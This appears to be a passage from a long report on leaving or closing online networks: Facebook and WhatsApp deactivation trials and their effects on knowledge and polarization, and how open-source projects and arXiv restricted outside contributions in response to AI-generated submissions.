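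They didn't make up for the lost news elsewhere. They reported getting political information from online news sites and television less often than the one-week group, and the total across all sources fell from 26 times a week to about 25. This may be because people had been counting newspaper articles they found on Facebook as news from the newspaper. The Süddeutsche Zeitung readers who took the AI quiz went to their newspaper more often, but they were already subscribers.

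### Why the knowledge score hardly moved

Allcott and colleagues' main measure of knowledge combined three sets of questions. People were asked about the candidates' policies, to pick out real news events from invented ones, and to tell true statements from false ones that were circulating about topics such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots. Leaving Facebook lowered the combined score by an estimated 0.033 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.069 to 0.003), so the true effect may be zero.

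The combined score hides two changes in opposite directions. Knowledge of news events fell by 0.098 standard deviations, a reliable result. The ability to tell true statements from false ones rose by 0.042. If knowledge of the candidates had not changed at all, the average of the three would be (−0.098 + 0.042 + 0)/3, or about −0.02. (The published figure is a little larger partly because an average of three scores varies less from person to person than a single score does, so the same change amounts to more standard deviations.)

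On individual questions, people who had left Facebook were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were more likely to wrongly believe that Donald Trump had announced an end to his rallies because of COVID-19. But they were less likely to believe three false claims, including that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Their belief in the true statements they were asked about alongside these claims did not change.

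The gain is less certain than the loss. Taken alone, an improvement of 0.042 would arise by chance only about one time in eighty (p = 0.012). But the researchers tested many outcomes, and on average one in twenty outcomes that had not changed would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. After they corrected for this, the gain no longer met the standard they had set in advance.

Both effects of leaving Facebook were small. Among people who stayed, college graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than people without a degree on knowledge of news events, and 0.57 higher on telling true statements from false ones. Five weeks without Facebook lowered people's news scores by about a fifth of the first gap and may have raised their scores on telling true from false by about a fourteenth of the second.

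This is roughly what we would expect from the numbers in Ruth's week. She now sees one false health claim instead of thirty, and nine true ones instead of seventy, so she should know less and be misled less. Neither score is obviously more important. Missing the news about Barrett did little harm to most people, but missing a recall of her tablets could put Ruth in hospital.

### Less posting, and hardly any change in polarization

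The largest effect was on taking part in politics. Allcott and colleagues counted six activities, from going to a rally to signing a petition.

| Effect of leaving, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Combined knowledge score | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | about 0.01 (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Dislike of the other party | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
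| Distance between the parties on issues | between −0.04 and 0.04 | between −0.04 and 0.04 |

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Their likelihood of voting stayed within about 1.6 percentage points of what it was before. The drop in posting matters most for error correction, because people who post less also correct fewer errors.

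Leaving Facebook for five weeks lowered dislike of the other party by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, a small effect that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the United States, this dislike has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the effect is real, five weeks away undid about a year and a half of that growth, which would be a respectable result for so short an absence.

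The average can also hide shifts that cancel out. Strong Democrats who left Facebook moved further from Republicans on the issues, while strong Republicans who left moved slightly closer to Democrats, though the second shift could be due to chance. Both shifts are consistent with people who left drifting towards the Democrats' positions. The vote results are too, because leaving lowered support for Trump by the equivalent of 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, though this effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, one benefit of leaving is less exposure to campaigns, and which party this helps depends on which campaign was using the platform better.

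Opinions on issues moved in the 2018 experiment but not in the 2020 one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential election fills television and conversation with politics, so leaving one platform makes less difference. The two studies also asked about different issues. The 2020 trial deserves more weight because it was larger, but people who left for years would spend most of that time outside presidential campaigns, as in 2018.

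People who had left didn't fully return. From the election to the end of December, they spent 23 percent less time on Facebook than the one-week group, and they trusted political information on it slightly less. This modestly supports Rao's idea that each retreat encourages the next, since even a paid absence left people less attached to the feed.

### Bosnia: leaving during a week of remembrance

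The American trials show what people stopped seeing, but give little evidence about whom they spent time with instead. A much smaller trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina gives more. The country's three main ethnic groups, Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, fought a war in the 1990s and still live largely apart, but they can read one another's posts because their languages are mutually intelligible.

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, ran their trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina from 7 to 14 July 2019, the week in which the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. They chose people who followed at least one Bosnian news or political page on Facebook and rarely used Twitter or Reddit. They randomized 556 people, and 353 finished the trial, including 159 who had left Facebook for the week. A program checked twice a day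 that the deactivated accounts were still off.

After a week without angry posts about the war, people's regard for the other groups fell by 0.24 standard deviations (standard error 0.105, 95 percent interval about −0.45 to −0.03), although the researchers had expected people to become warmer towards them. The index of regard combined five measures, including a "thermometer" of warm and cold feelings, which fell by 0.24, and willingness to cooperate with members of the other groups, which fell by 0.21. People's opinions of the other groups' character traits hardly changed.

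The results for knowledge and mood resembled the American ones. People who had left Facebook scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on a quiz of eight headlines (standard error 0.106), partly because they more often answered that they were unsure. They were also 0.37 standard deviations less anxious.

### What people fell back on

Asimovic and colleagues asked the people who had left Facebook how they used the time they saved. Most often, they said they saw more of their friends and family. In a town where nearly everybody belongs to one group, that meant they heard about the war from one side for a week.

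To test this explanation, the researchers looked up the ethnic make-up of each participant's town in the 2013 census. One of their measures is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different groups. In a town that is 95 percent Bosniak and 5 percent Serb, that chance is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 10 percent. In one that is 50 percent Bosniak, 30 percent Serb and 20 percent Croat, it is 62 percent. They split the participants at the median and repeated the analysis for each half.

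Leaving Facebook clearly lowered people's regard for the other groups in the less mixed towns but had no effect in the more mixed ones. Two other measures of diversity produced the same result. People in the more mixed towns still met members of the other groups at work or in shops, while in the less mixed towns Facebook may have been people's only contact with them.

The researchers then looked at participants' Facebook friends. 134 participants shared their friend lists, and the researchers estimated the ethnicity of about three quarters of the names. Leaving seemed to do more harm to people whose Facebook friends were more ethnically mixed than their towns, as the explanation predicts, but this result depended on how the researchers calculated the index of regard.

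Asimovic and colleagues read the posts of the country's most popular news pages and found mostly articles that stressed division, so people who left Facebook that week probably didn't miss many messages of reconciliation. They more likely missed seeing ordinary members of the other groups, or friends who got on with them. "We should not forget about the importance of offline factors," Asimovic says in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*.

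This is the most direct evidence on how leaving affects relations between groups, because the researchers had a measure of the circle people retreated to. It suggests that the effect depends on how that circle differs from the network they left. Ruth's chat had few people who disagreed with her about vaccines, while the forum had many. If her neighbours and colleagues disagree with her, she will still meet people on the other side. If they all agree with her, the forum may have been the only place where she got to know people on the other side as ordinary people, with sick children and a sense of humour.

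A closed trust network is probably less mixed than a town, because its members choose who joins and tend to invite people like themselves. However, the Bosnian result may not carry over to an argument about vaccines, because it concerns ethnic groups that fought a war within living memory and was measured during an especially emotional week.

### How well the Bosnian result holds up

The researchers' registered plan did not include the comparison of towns, and each half of the sample had only about 175 people. Small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. After learning their group, 92 of the 263 people assigned to leave Facebook did not confirm in time that they would take part, compared with 64 of the 258 assigned to stay. If the people most attached to friends in other groups were the least willing to give up Facebook, the two groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers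 found no sign of this in the characteristics they recorded, but the groups could still have differed in others.

The same team repeated the trial in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, found no overall effect on regard for the other group. As in Bosnia, the effect depended on how mixed people's offline circles were, but only among those who took part in 2021. Leaving Facebook again made people less anxious, but there was evidence that it made them less informed only among the 2021 participants.

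The Cyprus trial therefore weakens the claim that leaving Facebook makes people like other ethnic groups less. It gives some support to the narrower claim that the effect of leaving depends on people's offline circles. This evidence is stronger than another unplanned comparison would be, because the researchers were looking for a pattern they had seen before, but it would be stronger still if the pattern had appeared among all the participants.

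A French trial during the 2022 presidential election found no such effect. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate groups from 0 to 10. They measured the gap between ratings of people's own party and the party they liked least, and between ratings of citizens without an immigrant background and those of North African or sub-Saharan African background. Leaving Facebook changed neither gap. The data fit "no effect" between about 7 and 17 times better than they fit an effect, which is stronger evidence than a result that merely failed to reach significance. But an average across France could hide the Bosnian pattern if leaving made people colder towards other groups in less mixed places and warmer in more mixed ones.

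One result from the large American trial fits the Bosnian explanation poorly. Dislike of the other party fell somewhat more among rural residents who left Facebook than among the sample as a whole. If rural Americans live among people who vote as they do, the Bosnian pattern would predict the opposite. One possible reason is that American feeds showed people the other party mostly through its loudest supporters, so leaving removed more insults than friendly contact. Both results come from subgroups and either could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the effect of leaving depends on how people's offline company compares with what they had been seeing on Facebook.

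### A feed without reshares

When Ruth's friends paste a public post into the chat, they are sharing it much as Facebook users reshare posts. Another trial in the 2020 project measured how much people learn this way. Meta invited 14.6 million American users to the project, and 193,880 agreed to take part. For three months, the researchers removed every reshared post from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. These people kept their accounts and used Facebook almost as much as before.

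In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report that people whose Facebook feeds had reshared posts removed saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories. Their knowledge of the news fell, although the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for Facebook users in general. Participants' polarization and political attitudes did not change detectably.

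Removing reshares also changed whose posts filled the feed. According to Iyer, the share of posts from friends fell by ten percentage points, while the share from groups rose by eight and the share from public pages by two. Much of what friends post is evidently other people's material. The share of posts from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7 to 51.1 percent and the share from the other side from 20.7 to 19.7 percent, while the share from sources in the middle rose. Reshares had therefore been bringing in both like-minded and opposing material, and without them people's feeds became slightly more moderate and less informative.

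Ruth's chat is nearly the opposite of this feed, which removed reshares but kept pages and groups. She still gets reshares but has lost the public pages. The result is mildly encouraging for her because it suggests that people learn a good deal of news from what others pass on, but that helps her only while some of her friends still read the public web.

Two further trials in the same project changed what people saw even more, but had no greater effect on their opinions. In one, Facebook showed people about a third less content from like-minded friends, groups and pages for three months, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed. In the other, people saw posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, but polarization stayed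 the same.

Large changes to the feed may have done so little to people's opinions partly because the feed contained little politics. Links to political news made up 3.9 percent of what American adults saw on Facebook in those months. If people spent their time in the same proportion, someone who used the app for 43 minutes a day spent less than two of them on political news, not counting friends' own remarks on politics. In Ruth's forum, by contrast, almost every post she read was about the subject she had come for.

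### Weeks away from the feed

Five weeks was too short for the trial to detect a slow effect of Facebook on people's politics. Suppose Facebook had caused all the growth in Americans' dislike of the other party, 0.021 standard deviations a year, and that this growth stopped in people who left. After five weeks, their dislike would be only about 0.002 standard deviations lower than that of people who stayed. The trial's margin of error was about 0.03 in either direction, too wide to detect that difference. The trial can rule out that five weeks away undid much more than three years of growing hostility, but it can't rule out that staying on Facebook slowly increases hostility.

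The loss of news knowledge could shrink the longer people stay off Facebook. Asimovic and colleagues point out that news knowledge fell more in their one-week trial in Bosnia than in the month-long American one, perhaps because people need time to find other sources. Someone who leaves for good also has more reason to subscribe to a newspaper than someone who will return in a month. But the Bosnian and American participants differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

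Losing acquaintances also matters more the longer a retreat lasts. Paid participants got their friends and groups back when the trial ended. MIT researchers kept most of their distant contacts at first but made fewer new ones, a loss few people would notice within five weeks.

### When everyone else stays

Participants in these trials also left the platform while most of their friends stayed on it. Felton (2026), writing about the similar debate over social media and teenagers, considers this the most important limit of such experiments, because critics of social media are worried about what happened when nearly everybody joined. The researchers who ran the 2020 trial acknowledge the same problem, and add that news organisations might change what they cover if many people left at once.

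The gap between the two could be large. Suppose each of Ruth's eleven friends reads a public feed and has a 10 percent chance of seeing news of the recall there. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 percent, so Ruth will probably hear about it even though she has left. If ten of the eleven leave as well, the chance falls to 10 percent. A trial that removed only Ruth would correctly find that she loses little by leaving, but it would underestimate the loss when most of the group leaves.

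The trials also don't measure how a network changes when many people leave, because they compare leavers with a network that is still intact. In 2020, the roughly 5,000 people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks each posted less about politics, but they were too few to change anyone else's feed. If a tenth of all users had left, those who stayed would have had fewer people to correct them and might have seen a different mix of opinions.

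Trials in several countries would not solve this problem, but they could show whether the American results are typical. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* sets out the most ambitious one, a plan to pay people in 23 countries to use less social media for two weeks and then measure their knowledge of news, the hostility they meet online, their attitudes to other groups and their well-being. The team, led by Steve Rathje at New York University, expects more than 8,000 participants, according to the AXA Research Fund, and has run pilots with 894 people in three countries. It also plans to compare rich and poor countries, more and less equal ones, and democracies with other states. The multi-country results available so far are for WhatsApp. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* found that people who cut back on it were exposed to less misinformation,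 but it found no shift in their attitudes.

### Feeds from before ChatGPT

The American trials of 2018 and 2020, the Bosnian trial and the French trial all took place before ChatGPT's release. People who left Facebook in 2020 left a feed of friends, news outlets and some deliberate falsehoods, nearly all of it made by people. Nobody in these trials left because of bots, and a feed full of bots could change both the losses and the gains that Allcott and colleagues measured.

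The benefit of leaving would grow if synthetic content filled the feed with more false claims, or more persuasive ones. In 2020, people who deactivated Facebook lost 0.098 standard deviations of news knowledge and gained perhaps 0.042 in telling true claims from false. If the two count equally, the gain would have had to be more than twice as large to outweigh the loss. It might become that large in a feed with many more convincing falsehoods, though in the WhatsApp trials, people who saw fewer rumours didn't always judge them better.

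People could also lose less news knowledge by leaving a feed full of generated posts, because it has less room for news. But if they lose less because pharmacists and reporters have already left, the people who stay are less informed too. A trial comparing the two groups would then find a smaller difference even though nobody had become better informed.

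## Institutions that closed their doors to strangers: open-source projects and arXiv

In the deactivation trials, people left a network that carried on without them. In 2026, open-source software projects and arXiv, the free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, received so much AI-generated material that insiders stayed and restricted what strangers could submit. It is as if Ruth had stayed on her forum and the moderators had allowed only people known to a regular to post there.

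These institutions are the closest well-documented cases to an open network closing because of synthetic content. But they restrict only who can contribute, and anyone can still read what they publish, whereas Ruth gave up reading as well as posting.

### When effort stopped working as a filter

Anyone may read, change and share open-source code. Most projects keep theirs on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each project has a few maintainers who decide what goes into its official version. A stranger who wants to fix a bug copies the code, changes her copy and sends the maintainers a request to adopt the change, called a pull request. They read it, perhaps ask for revisions, and accept or decline it.

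GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how much work it took to contribute in the days of mailing lists. A newcomer had to subscribe, learn the group's customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. This work kept out some good people, and pull requests were meant to reduce it. AI has now removed most of the work that remained for contributors. A model can produce a pull request in seconds, but a maintainer still needs about as long as before to review one.

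*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 209 projects, argues that the effort of contributing used to keep the number of submissions down and show that the sender cared. Even a weak pull request could be worth a maintainer's time, because someone who had worked hard on it might become a good contributor. Maintainers can now learn little about the sender from a weak pull request.

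Suppose a maintainer can review 20 pull requests a week, and 20 arrive, ten of them useful. With AI, 200 arrive, 20 of them useful. If she can't tell which are useful without reviewing them, she will find on average two useful ones in the 20 she reviews. That is a fifth as many as before, even though strangers are submitting twice as many useful pull requests.

Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, interviewed Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991. The archive's volunteer moderators check whether a submission engages with its field, but arXiv has never checked whether papers are correct. An experienced moderator could often judge a submission at a glance from its prose. Language models write abstracts that pass this test, and the flaws appear only when somebody tries to follow the argument. When Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the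 universe, it produced a paper with figures and references in under five minutes and advised him to register at arXiv with an institutional email address.

Competent researchers can work faster with AI too. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent collect data on arXiv's submissions, run the statistics and draft a paper. This took about 3.75 hours, and he estimates the same work would normally take at least a week.

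### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built Vouch to replace the lost filter. A short blog post, *Vouch*, explains that people whom nobody has vouched for can't contribute. An existing contributor vouches for a newcomer by leaving a comment on the project's page or typing a command, and can "denounce" somebody in the same way, which blocks them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds. Vouch works on GitHub and elsewhere.

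In Ghostty, a maintainer has to vouch for each first-time contributor, who can then send any number of pull requests without asking again. Judging a person once takes much less effort than judging every piece of work, but someone who was approved in March can send careless AI code in June.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a case that vouching would not have stopped, because the contributor was already one of the project's leaders. A member of the committee that steers Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line pull request that he had generated with an AI tool. More than 80 developers signed a petition asking the project to ban AI-assisted contributions.

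Denouncing is meant for people who abuse their access. Ghostty keeps a public list of people it has denounced for bad AI contributions, and other projects may use it. This extends Coleman's argument for closure to people who have never met, since a spammer on a shared list loses access to every project that uses it.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If fifty projects each denounce a different honest newcomer every year, each project shuts out one honest person a year with separate lists, but fifty with a pooled list. Such mistakes seem likely, since people in the experiment with small discussion groups suspected others of using AI even when nobody had been given an AI tool. Nobody has published figures on how often maintainers denounce the wrong person.

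### Projects that accept no code from strangers

In February 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers switch off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. It later added lasting limits on pull requests from people without permission to change the code, with exemptions for those a project trusts. GitHub acknowledged that such restrictions can most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it made them optional.

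Some projects have gone as far as these controls allow. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, describe five projects that restrict outside code but keep other doors open:

| Project | Who can submit code | What strangers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybird, a web browser | Insiders only | Report bugs, test, join technical discussions |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Outsiders by invitation | Report problems, analyse them, explain the context |
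| Swamp | The internal team | Report problems and say what they need |
| Symfony Language Tools | Maintainers | Report problems and explain the context |
| Ghostty | People a maintainer has vouched for | Report problems, join discussions, ask for a vouch |

Bad AI code is only part of the reason. The maintainers of the first four projects write much of their own code with AI agents, and Robles and German argue that this makes outside help unattractive. Suppose a maintainer used to need eight hours to write a new feature and one hour to review a stranger's version, so the stranger saved her seven hours. If she can now get the feature from an agent and check it in half an hour, reviewing the stranger's version takes her half an hour longer than using the agent, even if the stranger wrote it by hand and wrote it well.

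If Robles and German are right, proof of personhood would not reopen these projects, because their maintainers are not trying to find out who is human. Better AI could then lead more projects to shut out strangers, even if every spammer gave up. Their evidence is the projects' own explanations, and nobody has measured how many hours maintainers save.

### What a project loses with its strangers

The first loss is outsiders' influence over whose needs the software meets. A programmer in Bangkok might find that her terminal program displays Thai badly, and that none of the maintainers reads Thai. Before the project closed to strangers, she could write the fix herself, and the maintainers only had to decide whether it was worth reviewing. Now she can only describe the problem and hope that someone assigns an agent to it. The maintainers still receive her report, but she can no longer raise its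 priority by writing the fix.

The second concerns who gets in. People vouch for people they know, who tend to be like them (homophily), so a project that admits newcomers by invitation may come to consist of people much like its founders. How much this matters depends on how close a connection a newcomer needs. If an acquaintance's word is enough, weak ties can still bring in people from other circles, as they did on LinkedIn.

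Robles and German worry most about who will run these projects later. Someone who sent a few small fixes used to learn how the program worked from the maintainers' comments, while the maintainers learned whether they could rely on her. After some years, she might become a maintainer. An agent can do the coding, but it won't take over when the founder retires. A project with two maintainers and good agents may release more software than ever, and its users will notice the lack of successors only when one of the maintainers leaves.

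All three costs are still unproven. Robles and German present them as open questions and expect the consequences to take years to appear. Earlier research found that projects with more diverse contributors tend to be more successful, but successful projects may simply attract a wider range of people. Robles and German do not recommend reopening projects to everyone, because the burden of reviewing contributions would return too. They want projects to train successors deliberately. Some projects already reserve easy tasks for beginners, and a few have banned AI from those tasks so that people can learn from them.

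### How common closed doors are

The five projects are unusual. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found that 245, about 12 percent, had rules on AI in contributions. They added the rules of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand. Of the 281, 83 percent permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 15 percent forbade it.

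They also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Close bad pull requests quickly, often without review | 91 |
| Ban or block the sender | 39 |
| Forbid fully autonomous agents | 26 |
| Restrict new or external contributors | 9 |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 |
| Add instructions for AI agents | 4 |
| Label suspect pull requests | 4 |
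| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 |
| Denounce people publicly | 3 |

Only twelve of the 188 restrict new contributors or refuse all pull requests. Even if all twelve were among the 2,000 popular projects, they would make up 0.6 percent of them. The usual response is to stay open to strangers and remove people faster.

The true number is probably higher, because Hora and colleagues looked for written AI rules and would have missed a project that switched off pull requests in its settings and announced it on a blog. Yang, He and Zhou also found projects that had suspended outside pull requests, but they chose their 67 projects for the variety of their rules, so their sample can't show how common such suspensions are. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised about half of the 92.

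### arXiv's endorsement rule

arXiv has long required an endorsement from anyone submitting to a subject for the first time, but in most fields an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Alumni and hospital staff often have such addresses too, and chatbots were telling people to use them. Ginsparg told Singh in October 2025 that the surge in submissions came mainly from new submitters, and that rejection rates, once low and stable, had climbed sharply since 2023.

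The mathematics section ended the shortcut on 10 December 2025, and the rest of arXiv followed on 21 January 2026. Newcomers to a subject now need a personal endorsement from an established author in it. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026). He added that AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions.

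An arXiv endorser must know the author or look at the paper, and judge whether it belongs in the field, but doesn't vouch that it is correct. In principle, a newcomer who knows nobody can get in by looking up which of a related paper's authors are qualified to endorse and writing to one of them. In practice, this shifts the work of review from arXiv's moderators to researchers with full inboxes, who have the same difficulty telling a fluent paper from a good one.

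The January change mainly affected newcomers at universities, because people without an institutional address already needed a personal endorsement. Their complaint is about the requirement itself. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that it systematically disadvantages people outside institutions and describes the researcher's proposal for a provisional route in which arXiv staff would review their papers. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". One exchange can't show how many people are in this position, but it does show that an independent researcher whose emails to endorsers go unanswered has nobody at arXiv to ask instead.

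### Whether newcomers stayed away

This is the one cost that somebody has measured. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, used records of about three million papers to count first-time submitters in 143 subject areas each week from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. Newcomers became about 13 percent rarer, relative to total submissions, after the rule took effect:

| Field | Change in newcomers relative to submissions | Average number of co-authors per researcher |
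|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | −49% | 14.1 |
| Economics | −49% | 2.8 |
| Computer science | −21% | 13.9 |
| Statistics | −12% | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | −6% | 2.4 |
| Physics | −6% | 89.6 |
| Electrical engineering | −5% | 8.6 |

Only the first three estimated changes are clearly distinguishable from chance. The timing suggests that the rule caused the drop. The number of newcomers in computer science fell by about 20 percent at the January deadline, while mathematics, where the rule had already applied for six weeks, showed no clear break then.

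A 13 percent fall in newcomers' share of submissions need not mean fewer newcomers. On average, newcomers made up about 21 percent of a subject area's weekly submissions, and a 13 percent fall would take that to 18 percent. If submissions meanwhile grew from 100 to 130 a week, roughly arXiv's growth over the past year, the number of newcomers would have risen from 21 to 23 a week. Without the rule, it would have risen to 27.

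Some of the missing newcomers may still be contributing papers, because Wang counts the person who uploads a paper. If a doctoral student's supervisor now uploads her paper because he needs no endorsement, she drops out of the count even though the paper still appears.

Wang argues that the rule did most harm in fields where researchers have few co-authors, because newcomers there struggle to find an endorser. The table gives this little support. Mathematicians have the fewest co-authors and lost hardly any newcomers, while quantitative biologists have more co-authors than computer scientists and lost more than twice as many newcomers. Wang's model predicts a fall of about 16 percent in a field like mathematics and 9 percent in one like physics, a much smaller difference than the one between economics and mathematics. A simpler explanation is that biologists and economists can post their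 papers elsewhere. Biologists have bioRxiv, a preprint server that screens papers without requiring anyone to vouch for the author, and economists have SSRN.

Wang compared arXiv with bioRxiv and found that bioRxiv's daily submissions rose from 178 to 202 after January. This shows that biologists had not stopped writing papers. It is weak evidence that the people arXiv turned away went to bioRxiv, because arXiv's quantitative biology section lost fewer than two newcomers a day, while bioRxiv gained 24 papers a day.

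Nobody has measured the quality of the papers that were never submitted. The 49 percent fall is a success if most of them were the rubbish Wijers had in mind, but a serious loss if most were by honest beginners. Comparing the rejection rate among newcomers before and after January would help settle this, but arXiv has not published those figures.

### Submissions kept rising

The rule did not stop the rise in submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support requests. In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers moderators were holding for closer review had risen even faster.

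Vouching doesn't restrict people who have already been admitted, and much of the growth may come from them. Contaldi compared mathematics papers from September 2025 and September 2026, leaving out those also listed under computer science. The number of papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203, and the number of different authors from 8,267 to 13,536. He attributes two thirds of the growth to the increase in authors and only 18 percent to each author writing more papers within the month.

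More authors in one month may not mean more newcomers, though. A mathematician who publishes every March and now also publishes in September counts as an extra author that September. This would reconcile Contaldi's result with Wang's. The growth in single-author papers fits this explanation too, since someone with an AI agent may not need a collaborator. Contaldi used only counts and authors' names, so he can't tell which papers AI helped to write, or whether they are any good.

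### Bans and quotas

In May 2026 arXiv tried a different remedy that applies to insiders and strangers alike. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote, 404 Media reported. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that examples include references to papers that don't exist, or a note left by the model asking the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year, some authors must submit papers that a reputable journal or conference has accepted, typically three, before arXiv treats them normally again.

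A ban restores some of the deterrent to bad submissions that AI removed, without requiring authors to know anyone. It also relies on strangers to correct errors, because any reader can report a paper that arXiv's detection software has missed. But it catches only careless authors, because one who deletes the model's note removes that evidence. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts praised the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

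Even imperfect policing could deter people who submit often. If arXiv caught one in ten unchecked papers, someone who submitted one every month would have a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of avoiding a ban for a year. Someone who submitted just one, to add a line to a CV, would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a ban.

Since 1 October arXiv has also limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time, and rejected papers count. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. The objection is fair in principle, but so far the limit has hardly reduced submissions. Contaldi calculated that it could have affected at most 23.5 percent of September's mathematics papers, the share with an author on three or more. According to Times Higher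 Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 papers in October.

### Closing only the flooded channel

SocArXiv, a separate archive for the social sciences, tried the narrowest closure. Its moderators were receiving too many papers about AI, so in November 2025 they stopped accepting them for about three months while they wrote a policy. Cohen (2026), the archive's director, says they made case-by-case exceptions for empirical research on AI in society. Honest researchers with papers about AI models had to go elsewhere during the pause, but newcomers could still submit papers on other subjects, such as housing.

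arXiv had done something similar in October 2025, when its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. These are the easiest papers to generate, because they need no new results. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a mathematical model to point out a hidden cost, which arises if the reviewers also rely on AI.

Suppose 100 papers address a question on which AI tools give the wrong answer. Thirty simply repeat the AI. Of the 70 written with care, 63 are right and 7 are wrong. Anyone who follows the majority sees 63 papers against 37 and gets the right answer. If AI-guided reviewers reject half of the papers that contradict the AI, about 32 remain against 37, and the majority is now wrong. In general, the majority is right as long as the share of papers that repeat the AI stays below

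1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*))

where *q* is the chance that a careful paper is right and *r* is the chance that a dissenting paper gets past the reviewers. With *q* at 0.9, the limit is 44 percent if every dissenting paper gets through and 26 percent if half do.

A preprint server that accepts everything protects dissent, but the flood of papers it lets in can push the share repeating the AI above 44 percent. The formula can't show which danger is greater at arXiv, because nobody has measured either share. The October rule covers only reviews and position papers, so an author with new results that contradict the AI can still post them without peer review.

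Open-source projects and arXiv both still let anyone read their material, which limits the loss of information. The Thai programmer can still download the program and, if the maintainers never fix it, repair her own copy and share it with others who read Thai. An economist without an endorsement can read every paper on arXiv and post her own elsewhere.

Open-source projects and arXiv differ more on error correction. Anyone can report a bug in Ladybird, and the maintainers want such reports. A reader who finds a mistake in an arXiv paper can write to the author, but a newcomer who wants to publish a refutation on arXiv needs an endorsement from the field whose work she is criticising. The open-source form of closure is therefore better for correcting errors, at least in principle.

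However, the open channels have to stay manageable, and AI can write bug reports as easily as code. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many programs rely on, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving a mass of AI-generated reports that each took hours to check. Of the rules that Hora and colleagues classified, 98 percent cover code but only 31 percent cover bug and security reports, so many projects have not yet decided what to do if they are flooded with AI-generated reports.

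Ruth's forum could copy the software projects and let anyone read and ask questions but only vouched members give advice. The fifty accounts praising the supplement could no longer pose as advisers, and Tom, whom the regulars know, could still answer her. The maker would probably have its accounts pose as patients instead and ask whether others had also felt better within a week. Ladybird's maintainers can test a reported bug by running the browser, but nobody on the forum can check whether a stranger's blood pressure fell.

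## When closing a network improves accuracy: models of group learning

Moving from the forum to the chat could make Ruth right more often or less often, depending on a few numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose again, as an illustration, that each person has a 60 percent chance of being right about the supplement, that the bots all post the wrong answer, and that Ruth believes the majority in either place.

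Suppose each person independently has a 60 percent chance of posting the right answer, and bots always post the wrong one. If bots write a share *b* of the posts, the right answer appears in 0.6 × (1 − *b*) of them on average, which is more than half only while *b* is below one sixth. In a thread of 1,000 posts with 100 from bots, the majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. With 250 from bots, it is almost always wrong.

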